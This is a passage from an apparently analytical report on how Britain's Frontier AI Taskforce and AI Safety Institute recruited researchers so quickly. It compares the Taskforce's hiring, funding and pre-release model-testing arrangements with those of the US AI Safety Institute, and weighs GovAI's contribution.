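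The Taskforce hired its first researchers under the same rules as any other department, and the special arrangement with the Civil Service Commission came a year later. This is fairly strong evidence that freedom from normal rules doesn't explain the speed. Existing exceptions for temporary staff must have helped. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". But DSIT and its predecessors hired hardly any AI researchers before 2023, even though those exceptions were already available.

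Blair and Hague also thought the two taskforces had quite different jobs. The vaccine unit had a clear goal and dealt mainly with laboratories and drug companies, so it needed relatively little from the rest of Whitehall. The AI unit would have to work with many departments and would first need to find out which problems it should work on. They therefore recommended a period of exploration and warned against defining a precise mission too soon.

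By September the Taskforce's job was to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, and it had to have something to show by 1 November, when the summit opened. Having a specific task and a deadline made it more like the vaccine unit than Blair and Hague had thought wise. It probably also made recruitment easier, because researchers knew what they would be doing and some could agree to help for a few months without leaving their jobs. Krueger, for example, joined to help plan the research before the summit.

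### London's supply of researchers

Blair and Hague wrote that most of the expertise in advanced AI was in the leading companies and hardly any of it was in Whitehall. They argued that DeepMind's headquarters had drawn exceptional people to London and that the European Union lacked a comparable depth of talent. If this local supply explains the Taskforce's speed, many of its recruits should have come from DeepMind.

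Irving had led a safety team at DeepMind, and the unnamed researchers of September 2023 included people with experience there. Summerfield had started collaborating with the company when it was a small start-up, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*. Senior people like these could also help recruit others, and Hogarth used their names to do so. But only one of the ten people in the table came straight from DeepMind.

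The Taskforce also looked for staff well beyond London. Leung came from OpenAI, an American company, and Hogarth met researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area before the summit. When the Institute announced its San Francisco office in May 2024, it cited access to global talent as one reason, which suggests that London could not supply everyone it wanted.

DeepMind also competed for the same people. Blair and Hague estimated that its budget, before it merged with Google's other AI team, was about £1 billion a year, mostly for salaries and computing. The Taskforce had £100 million in total, a tenth of DeepMind's budget for one year. London's researchers were probably useful to the government mainly because they could change jobs without moving to another city.

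Blair and Hague also warned that relying only on senior professors at Britain's best universities would be a mistake, because many had not kept up with the work in companies. The first two research leaders Hogarth named were from Oxford and Cambridge, but the warning may not have applied to them because both were fairly junior academics who specialised in modern machine learning.

### Public service and a vague promise

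Hogarth offered recruits the chance to test the most powerful models on behalf of the public. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said it was building the first team in any G7 government that could do this. The offer was credible coming from Hogarth, who, as Ritchie and colleagues report, had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

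Emran Mian, a DSIT director general, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the department had worried about attracting the right people and had been pleasantly surprised. He thought people came from industry because they agreed that companies should not assess their own work. He was defending his department's record, but his admission that officials had been worried makes his account more believable.

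Irving's *Why I joined AISI* is the most detailed explanation from a recruit. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer decisions. He also expected to have much more impact at the Institute than on a company's safety team. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the Institute was the better choice. Safety research inside companies can also speed up AI development, and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

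Irving did not cite access to unreleased models as a reason for joining. He would already have seen such models in his jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, so this may tell us little about the academics, for whom early access would have been new. But his account suggests that the Institute's purpose could attract a senior researcher without such access.

The promise was also vaguer than it sounded. The companies had agreed to "early or priority access", and TIME reports that a small team in Downing Street had to work out what this meant. The government asked for the models' weights, in effect full copies. The companies refused because they did not want to hand over their most valuable property, and because giving it to one government would make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat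 interface, and privately admitted that they should never have asked.

Matt Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that the government had not asked for the full weights "at this stage". This is hard to reconcile with TIME's account, unless he meant only the agreements then under negotiation.

A second dispute was over whether companies could watch the tests. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the questions could adjust its model to hide dangerous behaviour. The companies eventually agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers also kept classified information out of the models. Irving told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that could give detailed experimental advice about the first could do so about the second.

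Clifford said in November that the government was still negotiating the access agreements with the first three companies, so the researchers who joined in the summer did so months before anyone knew exactly what they could test. The promise of access probably still helped recruitment, because universities could not offer the same prospect. By February 2024 Hogarth could report that testing before release had begun.

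### The American institute

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Department of Commerce. Weeks in the table are counted from each government's first announcement.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the new body | 24 April 2023 | About 1 November 2023 |
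| Appointment of its head | 18 June 2023 (8 weeks) | 7 February 2024 (14 weeks) |
| First named research or safety leaders | 7 September 2023 (19 weeks) | 16 April 2024 (24 weeks) |
| Testing before release | Under way by 5 February 2024 (41 weeks) | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (39 to 43 weeks) |

Britain made its senior appointments five or six weeks faster than the United States. It was only slightly ahead on testing, allowing for the American date being for signed agreements and the British one for actual tests. Most of Britain's lead came from starting six months earlier, a political decision that had little to do with the supply of recruits.

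The US AI Safety Institute hired from similar places. The Washington Times (2024) reported that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had helped produce President Biden's executive order on AI. The Department of Commerce added five leaders in April 2024. According to FedScoop, some already worked for the administration, others were academics at two Californian universities, and one had been a manager at OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI manager, as head of AI safety. He had been on Hogarth's advisory board since September 2023.

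In several ways the United States should have found hiring easier. It had most of the leading AI companies and far more researchers. DSIT had begun with one researcher, whereas the American institute could draw on NIST's existing scientists. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly said it was also recruiting from MIT and Stanford. The institute had strong political support too. Biden's executive order set deadlines for federal agencies, and Kelly said the agencies had not missed any.

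The American institute had much less money. TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times the American one's. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that NIST was short of cash and was asking Congress for $65 million to implement important parts of the executive order. The ten-to-one figure may be too high, since Mian told MPs that the British institute's £100 million covered two financial years. If the American budget covered one year, the ratio was nearer five to one.

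Money therefore best explains the contrast between the two countries, even though British recruits often took large pay cuts. It let the Taskforce sign contracts with specialist companies, and Mian said that ministers had promised funding until the end of the decade to create certainty. The government was also paying for computers, and the Taskforce supported the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol on which its researchers would be able to run larger experiments. A researcher willing to accept a lower salary might still have refused a job without the computers to do it properly.

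Comparing two countries can't settle the matter. The American institute had a broader job, including writing guidance for companies and working with a consortium of 280 organisations, so it may not have needed as large a team of its own. Unlike the British institute, it didn't publish a running count of its technical staff. The British team may have grown much faster than the American one, even though senior appointments took about as long in both countries.

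### Countries without a GovAI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. All of them came after the British Taskforce. This could be because GovAI gave Britain an advantage, or because other governments copied the first country to try the idea.

The second explanation has more support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped set up the other bodies, partly because its own had done well. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart that would allow the two to lend each other staff. When a country received this kind of help, its institute's opening date is weak evidence of how quickly it could have built one alone.

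The American case also counts against a simple link between research centres and speed. The United States had many organisations working on AI policy, including RAND, which had hired people from GovAI, but they evidently did not make its institute faster than Britain's.

A fair test of whether GovAI helped the UK hire quickly would compare it with a country that had similar funding, political interest and access to AI researchers but no equivalent of GovAI. The test would also need dates and numbers for that country's hiring, but governments have published few of these. The international record so far is consistent with GovAI having helped but provides no real evidence that it did.

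### Testing models and knowing what to ask for

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said he would once have expected a government body that tested AI models to go "extraordinarily wrong". Ritchie and colleagues quote him as saying that the Institute instead moved as quickly as a technology start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model. Anthropic has an interest in good relations with the Institute, but Clark had seen it at work. He was praising its engineering and research, to which GovAI's fellowships contributed little.

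The government also needed people who knew which dangers to test for, what access to request, and what a company might reasonably refuse. Without this knowledge, officials could strain their relations with the companies unnecessarily, as they did by requesting model weights they turned out not to need.

GovAI's researchers had been working on these questions. In advice to the government a year earlier, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung had recommended structured access. They wanted it to prevent misuse, but anyone familiar with the idea would have known that people can use a model without receiving its weights. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which Toby Shevlane and Leung wrote with others, dealt directly with testing.

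It is not known whether officials asked GovAI about the weights. If they did not, they missed useful advice from an organisation that was lending staff to their department. If they did, either they ignored the advice or GovAI made the same mistake. None of these possibilities suggests that GovAI was guiding the negotiations that summer.

People with this knowledge were scarce, but some worked outside GovAI. The AI companies had policy teams, and think tanks such as CLTR had worked on similar problems. Some of the ideas had already spread more widely. Blair and Hague, for instance, recommended stricter conditions for researchers who wanted more computing power, much as GovAI and CLTR had in 2022. Even so, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* described a small but growing community of government staff around the world who could credibly claim expertise in AI governance and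 safety.

DSIT's officials learned quickly. Matt Clifford thought highly of them after ten weeks of negotiations, and if he was even roughly right, a GovAI alumnus's advantage over an able official would have been greatest in the summer of 2023 and much smaller by the end of the year.

Irving thought the worst shortage was of people, especially senior ones, who could do technical work useful for policy. GovAI's typical fellow had only half of this combination of technical and policy skills. Leung was not a machine-learning researcher, but at OpenAI she had worked on safety protocols for future models as well as on regulation and international governance.
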